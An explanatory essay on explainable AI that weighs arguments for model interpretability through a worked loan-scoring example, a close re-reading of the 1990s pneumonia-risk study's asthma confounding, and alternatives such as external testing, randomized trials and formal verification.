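# The case for explainable AI: verification, debugging, science and legal accountability

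## What is the argument that AI models must be explainable?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to show people why an AI model gave the output it gave. It is needed because engineers now build most AI models with machine learning, in which a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a program, often millions of them, until its outputs fit a large collection of examples. Nobody writes down the rules for, say, telling a safe borrower from a risky one. The finished model can be very accurate and still be a black box, meaning that people can see its outputs but cannot follow how it reaches them. This is usually because the model is complex, but even a short scoring formula is a black box to customers if it is kept secret from them.

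An explanation is information about why a model gave an output, or how it behaves in general, in a form that a given person can use. A complete printout of the numbers inside a neural network is not an explanation, because nobody can use it to understand what the model does.

People wanted AI to explain itself long before the current models existed. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, trace this wish to MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s with a substantial explanation component, and to a 1980s proposal that people should be able to read the results of machine learning in ordinary language. The need became more pressing in the 2010s, as deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of calculation, matched or exceeded human performance on a growing number of tasks. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*,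 argued that such models should be explainable so that people can verify them, improve them, learn from them and comply with the law.

### A black box that did no harm

The three researchers start from the premise that in many applications "one must not trust a black box system by default". They don't say this of all applications, and in their own example of an opaque system, the opacity caused no trouble.

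In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game baffled experts. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo some months before, said he had never seen a human play it. Hassabis (2026), the head of DeepMind, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that commentators first thought the move was a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Google DeepMind puts the chance of the move being played at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo combines a search through possible continuations with two neural networks. According to Google DeepMind, one network selects the next move and the other predicts the winner. Neither output includes a reason for the move, so they didn't help onlookers understand it.

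Samek and colleagues remark that AlphaGo's black box character "did not matter", but they think it does in medicine and self-driving cars. They point out that a single wrong prediction in a self-driving car can do great harm, whereas a bad move in Go can only lose a game. AlphaGo did lose its fourth game against Lee, with no further harm. It also seems to matter that the rules of Go settle who has won, so anyone could judge AlphaGo by its results without knowing how it found its moves. In a hospital, a wrong prediction can kill, and staff who follow a model's advice never see what would have happened to the same patient if they had ignored it.

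In *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Samek and Müller (2019) accept opacity in phone cameras and translation services that work well enough, because their failures have minor consequences. They object to opacity where a single wrong output could endanger health or lose a lot of money. This test considers only the stakes, which is probably too simple. It also matters how soon and how reliably people find out that a model was wrong.

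### The four reasons

Samek and colleagues put verification first in their 2017 list and use their strongest language for it. In health care, they write, the use of models that medical experts can interpret and verify is "an absolute necessity". Their evidence is a pneumonia-risk model that rated asthma patients as low-risk because hospitals had monitored them more closely. They also want a guarantee that a self-driving car's model relies on the right features of the scene, and they call explainable models a prerequisite for that guarantee.

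This conclusion does not follow from the premise alone. Withholding trust by default means withholding it until there is evidence, but the premise does not specify what evidence would be enough. A long record of correct outputs on new cases might be. The conclusion of "absolute necessity" requires the further claim that no such record is enough unless someone can also see how the model works. The 2017 paper supports that claim with one worrying example but gives no general argument for it.

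The three authors word their argument about improving AI systems more mildly. Engineers must know a system's weaknesses before they can fix it, and both weaknesses and biases in the data are harder to find in a black box. Two models can also classify equally well while relying on very different features of the input, so their accuracy gives an engineer no reason to prefer either. The three authors say that choosing the more appropriate model requires explainability.

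The most hopeful reason for explainability is that people could learn from the system. A model trained on millions of examples may have picked up patterns that no human could find unaided, and an explanation might reveal them. Samek and Müller again use move 37 as an example, supposing that professional players have by now adopted AlphaGo's new strategies. They also conclude that in physics, chemistry and biology, where researchers care more about finding laws of nature than about predicting some quantity, "only models which are explainable are useful". The Go example fits this conclusion badly, because AlphaGo didn't explain its moves. As Samek and Müller themselves observe, later play revealed the purpose of move 37, so professionals could learn from it by watching the game.

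The legal argument concerns responsibility and individual rights. When a system makes a wrong decision, someone has to bear responsibility, and Samek and colleagues doubt that courts and lawmakers can find satisfactory answers while the system is a black box. Someone refused a bank loan may also want to know why, and Samek and colleagues argue that only an explainable system can provide the answer. They add that new European Union rules contain a "right to explanation".

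### What an explanation looks like: a refused loan

What would it mean to tell that person why? Take a lender with a very simple model, in which income and debt are in thousands of euros:

score = 0.04 × income − 0.5 × missed payments − 0.02 × debt

The lender approves any application that scores 1.0 or more. An applicant with an income of 40, one missed payment and a debt of 10 scores 0.9, so the lender turns the application down.

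This model is interpretable because its form is simple enough for people to read its workings directly. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. The formula is also a global explanation, because it covers all of the model's behaviour. The applicant more likely wants a local explanation of a single output.

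Feature attribution, a common kind of local explanation, gives each input a number for its share in the output. The obvious method here is to multiply each input by its weight. The lender could also calculate how far each input moved the score from that of a reference applicant, such as one with an income of 50, no missed payments and a debt of 10, who would score 1.8.

| | Income | Missed payments | Debt | Total |
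|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw contribution to the score | +1.6 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| Contribution relative to the reference applicant | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.9 |

Both rows are correct, but income has opposite signs in them. Income is the only factor in the applicant's favour in the raw figures, but when measured against the reference, it hurts the applicant almost as much as the missed payment does. The model is the same in both rows. Whoever writes the explanation chooses the reference, and a reference income of 30 would make income's contribution positive again.

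A counterfactual explanation doesn't require choosing a reference. It describes how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. For example, the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had had an income of 42.5, or no missed payment. This gives the applicant something to aim for, although the applicant can't undo a missed payment. There are usually several counterfactuals, so someone still has to choose among them. Cutting the debt from 10 to 5 would also have brought the score to exactly 1.0, even though debt contributes zero in the second row of the table. An applicant who took that zero to mean "my debt makes no difference" would miss a way to get the loan.

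The arithmetic is easy because each input adds to the score separately. When inputs interact, an input's contribution depends on which others have already been counted. If the lender also took 0.3 off the score of anyone who both earned under 45 and had missed a payment, that 0.3 would be attributed to whichever of the two inputs was counted second. Shapley values, a rule from cooperative game theory, remove this arbitrariness by averaging each input's contribution over every possible order, which here splits the 0.3 evenly.

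Lundberg and Lee built their method, SHAP, on this rule. They proved that among explanations that add up one contribution per input, only Shapley values meet three conditions at once. The contributions must sum to the model's output, a missing input must get no credit, and an input must not lose credit if the model changes to depend on it more. For a formula like the lender's with statistically independent inputs, SHAP multiplies each weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. This is the calculation in the second row, with averages in place of the reference applicant's values. The proof does not establish that the average is the right comparison for every question.

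Now suppose the lender replaces the formula with a neural network. Nobody can read the weights any more, so a separate method has to explain the network's outputs after training, which is called post-hoc explanation. Some methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. They may, for example, raise the income figure step by step until the output flips, or fit a simple formula to the network's outputs for similar applicants. Others, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, use the network's internal structure to divide an output among the inputs. For images, researchers draw the result as a heatmap over the picture. In one heatmap that Samek and colleagues show, the bird's red comb and wattle stand out in a photograph that the network had correctly labelled "rooster".

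The formula was its own explanation, but a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and can misdescribe it. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computed. Martens and colleagues give the example of a lender that cites "employment stability" to a rejected customer when the model doesn't use it. They also distinguish two questions that are easy to confuse, why the system denied me credit and why I am not creditworthy. Even a perfectly faithful explanation answers only the first. The weight of 0.04 on income describes the lender's formula, but other evidence is needed to show whether better-paid people repay more reliably.

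### Four purposes, four audiences

Of the four reasons, verification matters to whoever approves a model for use, improvement to the engineer, learning to the scientist, and the legal reason mainly to the person a decision affects. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) argue in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* that nobody agrees on what "explainable" means because several communities use the word, with concerns that are broadly compatible but not identical.

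In the loan example, each party needs a different explanation. A regulator deciding whether to allow the model would want the whole formula, or the best available summary of it, and would care little about one applicant. An engineer would want every feature's contribution to the decision in cases where the lender lost money. An economist would ask whether the pattern holds outside the lender's files. The applicant mostly needs the counterfactual. Martens and colleagues describe a rejected applicant who receives a SHAP list of a hundred features, when the lender could have said in one sentence that 200 dollars more income would have been enough for approval. Samek and Müller make a similar division in medicine, where the patient gets a plain remark about high blood sugar, the doctor gets unusual relations between blood values, and the hospital or drug regulator gets patterns across many patients.

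*Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) adds a group that the 2017 list does not treat separately, the people who use a model's output to make decisions, such as doctors. They need to know when to rely on the output and when to overrule it. Martens and colleagues also add the purpose of getting people to accept a system. This fits poorly with the other purposes because an explanation can win acceptance without being faithful to the model. Samek and Müller come close to conceding this when they write that explanations usually make patients feel better even if the patients lack the medical knowledge to check them.

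### Helps, necessary, enough

"AI models must be explainable" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one may be worthless for another. Someone may claim that explanation helps with a purpose, that it is necessary for the purpose, or that it is enough. To show that it helps, one compares people who have explanations with people who do not. A claim of necessity falls as soon as someone achieves the purpose by other means, and a claim that explanation is enough falls when people had a faithful explanation in front of them and the purpose failed anyway. For the four purposes the claims come to this:

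| Purpose and audience | Explanation helps | Explanation is necessary | Explanation is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (approver) | Approvers who see explanations catch dangerous faults that they would otherwise miss. | No amount of testing justifies reliance on a model that nobody can follow. | An approver who sees a faithful explanation will recognise a dangerous model and stop it. |
| Improvement (engineer) | Engineers with explanations find and repair more faults, or do so faster. | Some important faults stay hidden, or beyond repair, without explanations. | Once engineers know why a model fails, they can make it work. |
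| Learning (scientist) | Explanations suggest hypotheses worth testing. | A model that only predicts is of no use to science. | What an explanation reveals about the model also holds for the world. |
| Compliance (affected person) | Explanations make it easier to understand a decision and contest it. | Nobody can meet the legal duties, or assign responsibility, without explanations. | A person who has received an explanation has received what the law owes. |

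Samek and colleagues argue that explanation is necessary for verification, science and the law. For improving models, they mostly claim that it helps, except when they discuss choosing between equally accurate models. By 2019 the claims were weaker. Samek and Müller write of the advantages of transparency "and at times" of its necessity, say that in the sciences the patterns are "often" more important than the prediction, and admit that it is not yet clear how the legal requirements will work in practice. The weaker version is easier to believe, but it gives a hospital or a lawmaker much less reason to forbid a black box that performs well.

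The pneumonia example relies on the assumption that explanation is enough, though neither paper states this outright and Martens and colleagues warn that explanations are not automatically a remedy. Samek and colleagues write that a medical doctor "would immediately recognize" that the model had learned something false. This is a prediction about what doctors do when they see how a model works, and the 2017 paper does not test it.

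## What happened in the pneumonia-risk study, and what does it show?

The doctors on the original pneumonia project saw a finding like the one Samek and colleagues describe, but it did not come from a neural network, and the doctors did not call it false.

In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to lower the cost of treating pneumonia by finding patients who could safely recover at home. Hospital care cost 18 to 28 times as much as home care, according to *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). They planned to use a model to predict each patient's chance of dying, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and send low-risk patients home with antibiotics.

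The team worked with two datasets. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues describe one of them in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997). It covered 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s, about 11% of whom died. The researchers used 46 facts about each patient from the start of the hospital stay, such as age, breathing rate and blood values. They trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the rest.

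*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, as measured by AUC. This is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one dataset the network scored 0.86, while logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs much as the lender's formula does and turns the sum into a probability, scored 0.77. This often-quoted gap doesn't come from the 14,199 patients, on whom the network led by only about 0.02. Cooper and colleagues had measured how many of the patients each model expected to survive had died, and by that measure all eight models were within one percentage point of each other. They estimated that reliably separating the other models from logistic regression would take at least 27,000 test patients, and in some comparisons over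 two million.

One of the eight methods produced if-then rules that people could read. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives an example in which patients count as low-risk if they are younger than 23 and their blood oxygen is above a certain level. The method also produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's chance of dying. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) recounts how the team took this rule to the doctors, who considered asthma a serious risk factor but, after some thought, said that the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals treat them as urgent cases and may send them straight to intensive care. This care worked so well that they died less often than other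 pneumonia patients. A model that used this pattern to advise on admissions might recommend sending asthmatics home, even though their lower death rate depended on hospital care.

The team chose logistic regression over the neural network. The regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but it had a single weight for asthma, which the researchers could change from negative to positive or to zero.

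### What the retelling changes

Samek and colleagues present the study as a case of one AI system that "arrives at totally wrong conclusions". In their version, the system rated asthmatics with heart problems as being at much lower risk than healthy people, and relying on it would have increased pneumonia deaths.

Most of this account needs correcting. The rule came from a model that people could read, and nobody found it in the neural network. Caruana and colleagues inferred that if the rule learner had found the pattern, the network had "certainly" found it as well. In his 2017 slides, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana writes only that it "probably did, too". The inference is plausible because the network was trained on the same patients and was better at picking up patterns. Someone could have checked it by entering the same patients into the network twice,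 once with asthma and once without, and comparing the predicted risks, but Caruana doesn't mention such a check in any of his accounts.

Asthmatics in the study did die less often than other pneumonia patients. The heart disease finding was separate and came two decades later. No hospital used the network on patients, so it caused no deaths. The claim that it would have raised total deaths is a guess, because the network might have harmed asthmatics but helped other patients by predicting their risk more accurately. Nobody has worked out the net effect.

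The retelling also leaves out why the team rejected the network. They knew several ways to deal with the asthma problem. They could retrain the network without asthmatics, remove asthma from the inputs, or relabel every asthmatic in the training data as having died, which would reflect the care they had needed but confuse it with dying. Caruana and colleagues write that the team rejected the network because it was hard to know what else might need fixing. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might advise against admitting them.

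The argument from unknown faults is stronger than the simple story, because fixing the asthma error would leave any unknown faults in place. But it doesn't show that the readable alternative was safe. According to Caruana, the rule learner produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, although he believes the network had learned those patterns. Doctors could therefore learn little about the network from a set of rules with no apparent faults, and they could question only the patterns they were shown.

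The argument also leaves out what a hospital gives up by choosing a less accurate model. In 2005 Cooper, Caruana and colleagues concluded that even small gains in predictive performance would probably improve care significantly, and that it was important to seek models that predict as well as possible. That is hard to reconcile with rejecting the best predictor on principle. For the 14,199 patients, the network's lead was small, so caution seems to have sacrificed little accuracy. With a lead like 0.86 to 0.77, someone would have had to weigh the network's possible faults against the mistakes the weaker model would certainly make.

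### Right for an insurer, dangerous for a hospital

How can a true pattern be dangerous? Some invented figures make it easier to see. Suppose that 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia die without intensive care and 5% die with it, and that hospitals give intensive care to 95% of them. Out of 10,000 asthmatics:

| Care (invented figures) | Patients | Death rate | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 9,500 | 5% | 475 |
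| No intensive care | 500 | 20% | 100 |
| All asthmatics | 10,000 | 5.75% | 575 |

If 10% of other pneumonia patients die and a smaller share of asthmatics do, a model that knows who has asthma but not what care each patient received will correctly predict a lower risk for asthmatics. Statisticians call this confounding because the treatment depends on the asthma and also affects the outcome, so the death rate reflects both the danger of the disease and the benefit of the care.

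The 5.75% is the right number for an insurer estimating how many policyholders will die, as long as hospitals keep treating asthmatics as they do now. Caruana likewise writes that the model suits insurance but needs repair before anyone uses it for admissions.

The hospital needs to know what would happen to this patient at home. In the notation of causal inference, the model estimates P(death | findings), the share of patients with these findings who died under the care they received, but the hospital needs P(death | findings, do(home)), the share who would die if doctors sent all of them home. For asthmatics, the first is 5.75% and the second is 20%. A hospital that mistook the first for the second and sent all 10,000 asthmatics home would see 2,000 deaths instead of the 575 it expected.

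An admission decision depends on how much admission would lower a patient's risk of death, and even the second number doesn't quite measure that. Suppose home care would raise the death rate of the other patients from 10% to 12%. Admission would then save two in a hundred of them, compared with about fourteen in a hundred asthmatics. A hospital short of beds should therefore take the asthmatics first, but a model that ranks patients by their recorded death rate puts them last.

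Testing the model on new patients from the same hospitals won't reveal this problem. The asthmatics among them also received intensive care and mostly survived, so the dangerous prediction counts as correct and raises the model's score.

### A model that people can edit

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients with a kind of model that they hoped would be as accurate as a black box and still readable. A generalized additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. Their version also includes some terms for pairs of inputs:

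g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the probability of death, p. The function g converts p to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which contributions can be added. β₀ is the baseline, each fⱼ is the curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for two inputs together, which can be drawn as a heatmap. Each fⱼ can take whatever shape fits the data, whereas in logistic regression it has to be a straight line.

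A baseline risk of 10% corresponds to log odds of about −2.2. On the graph for age, a patient of 86 gets +0.35, which raises the risk to about 14% if everything else is average. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1, and the age and fever together bring the risk to about 30%. Anyone can follow this sum from the graphs. The pairs of inputs cover cases where one input changes the effect of another. For example, cancer adds most to the risk of the youngest patients.

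Training first fits the curves for single inputs as well as it can, then searches for pairs of inputs that explain what is left over. The pneumonia model uses 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which makes 56 terms in all. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees, and 0.843 for logistic regression. Caruana and colleagues say that these differences are not huge. Part of the lead over logistic regression comes from input preparation. Medical experts had cut continuous measurements such as age into ranges for the logistic regression, and when the additive model had to use the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

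The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. An expert can repair it by erasing its graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so removing one doesn't shift the model's average prediction. But to redraw the graph, the expert needs to know how much asthma should raise the risk. With the invented figures, and asthma as the only input, training would place asthmatics about 0.6 below other patients on the log-odds scale. Erasing the term would give them the same 10% predicted risk as everyone else, half the 20% they would face at home. The correct value would be about 0.8 above other patients, and a model with no record of treatment can't supply it. Caruana and colleagues report no test of an edited pneumonia model, and in 2017 Caruana still listed tools for showing how an edit affects different kinds of patients as work in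 progress.

Leaving asthma out of the data might not remove its effect, because a model could infer it from other inputs. The 46 inputs include a yes-or-no entry for each of ten diseases, asthma among them, and a count of how many of the ten the patient has. Subtracting the other nine entries from the count gives the asthma entry, and a neural network could learn to do the same. Without the count, wheezing and chronic lung disease would still give partial clues. Caruana therefore advises people to keep such inputs during training, so that they can see the pattern, and to edit the model afterwards. This should work better than deletion, but it may not remove the whole effect. The model may have learned part of it through the wheezing graph or the count, and that part remains after someone erases the asthma graph.

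### What else the graphs turned up

The re-analysis also gave some support to the worry that the model could have other faults that nobody knew about. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had received earlier and more aggressive care, and wanted further investigation before anyone edited these terms. Caruana later added heart disease to these conditions, and in his 2022 slides, *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, he added an obstructed airway. There he also tells people in health care not to use logistic regression, which his own team had once chosen for safety, saying that it is inaccurate and can mislead.

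The chest pain finding may be less clear than it looks. The only chest pain entry in the 1997 list of inputs is "pleuritic" chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. The other patient-history entries match those in the 2015 paper, so this is almost certainly the input listed there as a history of chest pain. If so, it may describe the current illness, and the explanation that these patients had learned to seek care early would fit less well. The two lists also disagree on whether the blood pressure is systolic or diastolic. Caruana notes in his 2017 slides that additive models are intelligible only if their inputs are. A wrong label can lead a doctor to a sensible explanation for the wrong input.

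The graph for heart rate was also surprising because it had no data between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The database recorded every normal value as zero. The graph made this obvious, but the 1997 paper had already explained it in a note under its list of inputs.

Reading every term also gets harder as models grow. Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using data on 195,901 patients with 3,956 inputs each. It matched the best black-box model they tried, with an AUC of 0.783, but it had more than 4,000 terms. For each of three patients, they showed the six terms that contributed most to the predicted risk. One patient had been admitted 40 times, which adequately explains a high predicted risk. But people found the asthma problem by seeing a rule about a whole group, and Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that experts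 can't carefully examine every term when there are thousands.

### Who found the fault, the readable model or the doctors?

The readable rule drew attention to asthma, one of 46 inputs, but the doctors had to supply the information about why asthmatics survived and what would happen to them at home. Caruana and colleagues are clear that their additive models show correlations and that people have to work out the causes.

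The doctors' explanation may not have been complete either. By 2015 it was stated without qualification that asthmatics usually went directly to intensive care, but in Caruana's account of the meeting, the doctors said "probably" and mentioned intensive care only as a possibility. The 46 inputs don't include treatment. Differences in who was admitted could also produce the same pattern. If hospitals admitted asthmatics with mild pneumonia as a precaution, but admitted other people only when they were seriously ill, the asthmatics in the database would die less often even if intensive care helped none of them. The blood values and other findings would account for some of that difference in severity, though probably not all of it. The rule is a poor guide to admissions under either explanation, but how much danger an asthmatic would be in at home depends on which one is right.

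The doctors were also lucky that the rule pointed in such an odd direction, because people notice confounding in a readable model when it reverses an effect. If confounding only shrinks the effect, the model looks sensible but is still dangerous. For example, if 60% of asthmatics received intensive care instead of the invented 95%, their death rate would be 11%, slightly above the 10% of other patients. A doctor who read "asthma slightly raises the risk" would probably accept it, although an asthmatic's risk at home would still be 20%.

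### Other ways to find it

In 1995, Ambrosino and colleagues described the general flaw, which could be seen without inspecting a model. Their data covered only people in hospital, so any model trained on that data predicted the risk of dying in hospital. The doctors wanted at most about 1% of the patients labelled low-risk to die. One set of rules met this target, with 15 deaths among 1,521 such patients in the test data. But all 1,521 had been in hospital, so the result couldn't show that they would have been safe at home.

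The 1997 paper also states the assumption the plan depended on, that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. By the doctors' account, this is false for asthmatics. If someone had asked the doctors which patients it might fail for, they could well have immediately named asthmatics, whom they already considered high-risk. No paper reports that anyone asked, so this is conjecture.

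A causal analysis would have needed data on patients treated at home, and the team did plan to use some. Cooper and colleagues thought it unethical to run the ideal experiment, which would send patients home or to hospital at random. Records of ordinary care are the next best source, but they offer few comparisons for the patients at greatest risk. If doctors send nearly every patient with asthma to intensive care, few remain for comparison, and those few may differ in ways nobody recorded.

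Choosing a better target is simpler. The 2005 study used data on both inpatients and outpatients and predicted "dire outcomes", which included death, severe complications and certain admissions to intensive care. An asthmatic who survived respiratory failure in intensive care would count as having had a dire outcome, so much of the false appearance of safety should disappear. An asthmatic whom doctors admitted only as a precaution, and who did well, would still look safe. Cooper and colleagues say they chose the broader target because doctors consider more than death when deciding where to treat someone. They made that choice by thinking about the treatment decision, without using an explanation of a model.

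The researchers had also proposed in 1997 to give the finished tool to some doctors, chosen at random, and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Such a trial directly measures the tool's effect on patients, and it works just as well for a black box. But it might take many patients to detect harm to a small group such as asthmatics, and some of them would have been sent home by then. The rule learner's output let the researchers spot this possible harm before any patient was at risk.

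## Can a model be verified without being explained?

Some people argue that a model can't be verified without being explained, because of the way engineers usually test models. Engineers train a model on most of the cases they collect and test it on the rest, so both sets come from the same hospitals, machines and record-keeping habits. If the training cases contain a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the data but misleads in use, the test cases will contain it too. A model that relies on the pattern still scores well, so a good score can't show that the model relies on the right inputs. The fault appears only when the pattern breaks, and by then a hospital may be using the model on patients. On this argument, only a view of the model's reasons can reveal the fault in time.

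Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for its sickest patients, and tests two models on 1,000 chest images, half of them from people with pneumonia. The portable machine took 450 of the 500 pneumonia images but only 50 of the other 500. One model relies on features of the lungs and gets 900 images right. The other has learned only to recognise images from the portable machine, and it also gets 900 right by labelling all of those images, and no others, as pneumonia.

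The two models' scores are identical, so the argument is correct until its last step. But a second hospital that uses portable machines for everyone could tell the models apart by testing them, without looking inside either. The bad model would label every image there as pneumonia, and if half the patients were healthy, it would get only half the images right. Other methods can therefore serve some of the purposes of explanation, and it matters how much each can guarantee.

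### Other hospitals, trials and proofs

Testing at another site works if the misleading pattern doesn't hold there. If the second hospital also reserves its portable machine for the sickest patients, the bad model scores 900 again. The 14,199 patients in the pneumonia study came from 78 hospitals, but the asthma pattern still appeared in their records, perhaps because hospitals routinely treated asthmatics urgently. Data from more hospitals like these would have added to the evidence for a dangerous model.

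Testers can also break the pattern themselves, for example by editing the portable machine's marks out of an image and running the model again, though they still have to suspect that the model relies on those marks. The result of this test is also a counterfactual explanation, so the line between testing and explaining is not sharp.

The number of test cases also limits what testing can show. If a model makes no serious mistake in n independent cases, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of serious mistakes is below about 3/n, because a model with that rate would get through n cases without one only about 5% of the time. Three thousand cases without a serious mistake therefore support a claim of fewer than one in a thousand. Certifiers of large aeroplanes generally want catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take three billion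 flight hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years in the air.

A randomized trial measures what happens to patients when doctors use the model, so it can expose a model that predicts well but gives bad advice. But average results can hide harm to a small group. Suppose the doctors of 1,000 pneumonia patients use a model and the doctors of another 1,000 don't, with 50 asthmatics in each group. With the invented death rates from the pneumonia example, about 3 asthmatics die under ordinary care, and 10 die if doctors send them all home on the model's advice. If using the model also cuts the death rate of everyone else from 10% to 9%, their deaths fall from 95 to about 86. The totals are 98 deaths without the model and 96 with it. The researchers would see the harm only if they looked at asthmatics separately, and even then the difference between 10 deaths and 3 could be due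 to chance.

Formal verification avoids sampling altogether. It proves that a stated property holds for every input in a range. Take a toy neural network for the lender, with income and debt again in thousands of euros:

a = max(0, 0.04 × income − 0.02 × debt)

b = max(0, 0.05 × debt − 0.5)

score = a − 0.5 × b

The lender wants a guarantee that everyone with an income between 50 and 60 and a debt of at most 20 scores at least 1.0. Within that range, a is smallest when income is 50 and debt is 20, which gives 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6. The largest possible b is 0.5, also at a debt of 20. The score therefore can't fall below 1.6 − 0.25 = 1.35, which is above the required 1.0. This bound covers every applicant in the range, including those nobody will test, and proving it doesn't require understanding why the network weighs debt as it does.

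In a large network, the worst cases for different units may belong to different applicants. Simple bounds like these are then too pessimistic, and the method can fail to prove a property that is true. More exact methods exist, but they need much more computation. Stating the property is a harder problem. A hospital could try to prove that asthma never lowers the predicted risk, and the attempt would expose the fault in a network that had learned the asthma pattern, but someone would first have to think of checking asthma. For a self-driving car, nobody can write a formula for "every image that contains a pedestrian", so the property that matters most can't be proved.

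In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) describe ISO/PAS 21448, a road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken. They conclude from it that an algorithm can work as its makers trained it to but not as they intended. A proof can show that a model meets its specification, but people have to judge whether the specification describes what they wanted.

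### Rudin's case for readable models

All these methods work only if someone suspects the right fault or happens to choose a test site that exposes it. A readable model can show people a fault they weren't looking for, as it did with asthma, and this is probably the best reason to want one.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people need an interpretable model to understand how decisions are made, not a post-hoc explanation of a black box. She writes that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would equal it, so people could use the explanation instead. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases. If it is right 90% of the time, users don't know which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

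Even a formula that closely matches a model's outputs can mislead people about how the model works. COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores, found that the formula depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a formula can reproduce the scores by using race even if COMPAS never does. She claims only that the formula can't show whether COMPAS uses race.

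Her dilemma applies to the kind of explanation she defines, a second model meant to copy most of the first, but not to every post-hoc explanation. If a lender tells an applicant that an income of 42.5 would have led to approval, anyone who can run the network can check that statement, and it can be exactly true even though it couldn't replace the network. But an explanation that is faithful about one thing can leave out the rest, and the part left out may contain the fault the approver needs to find.

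Rudin also gives practical reasons to prefer readable models. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, so a judge has to consider that separately, and some judges may not know it is missing. A readable model would make the omission obvious. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. A readable model with 130 inputs would have the same problem, though someone might more easily notice that an entry had distorted the result.

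*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and doubts that a black box is ever necessary for a high-stakes decision. One example is from the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with a company's secret model. Rudin writes that pollution models based on machine learning have rated highly polluted air as safe to breathe. This failure is serious, but it is a weak argument for explanation because air sensors can measure pollution within hours. Comparing the model's ratings with sensor readings would have exposed the error even if the model had stayed secret.

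### Aspirin and lithium

Samek and colleagues called explanation an absolute necessity in medicine, but doctors have long used treatments that nobody could explain. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) argues from this history that demonstrated accuracy and reliability matter more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is uncertain. Plausible theories about mechanisms, meanwhile, have often led medicine astray. London concludes that regulators should limit each system to the tasks it has been tested on.

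The comparison with drugs supports less than it seems to. Regulators approve a drug because patients who took it in trials did better than patients who did not. The corresponding evidence for a model is a trial of its use, but most accuracy figures come from old records. The pneumonia models were accurate on such records but would still have been unsafe for deciding which patients to send home. London's restriction to tested tasks partly addresses this problem, if the tests cover the decisions made using the model as well as its predictions.

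Verification is also harder because a model's inputs can drift. An aspirin tablet made today contains the same molecule as one made in 1950. A model may also stay the same after approval, but its inputs change when a hospital buys new scanners, a laboratory changes its blood test or doctors start to treat a disease differently. The model can also change its own inputs. If doctors act on its predictions, the next year's patients will have had different care.

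The analogy with drugs still holds, because the conditions in which drugs are used also change. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, and health services respond by tracking resistance and changing their advice. Hospitals could likewise track a model's inputs and errors and withdraw it when they shift. But the analogy can't support a single approval that lasts indefinitely. Monitoring also requires outcomes that show whether the model was right, and hospitals don't always get these once doctors follow the model's advice.

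In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend tolerating black boxes by appealing to reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People trust a thermometer on these grounds without knowing how it works. For a medical model, the signs of a reliable process include software checks, robustness tests, a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement. Durán and Jongsma add that a doctor may be justified in believing the output and still need further reasons to act on it.

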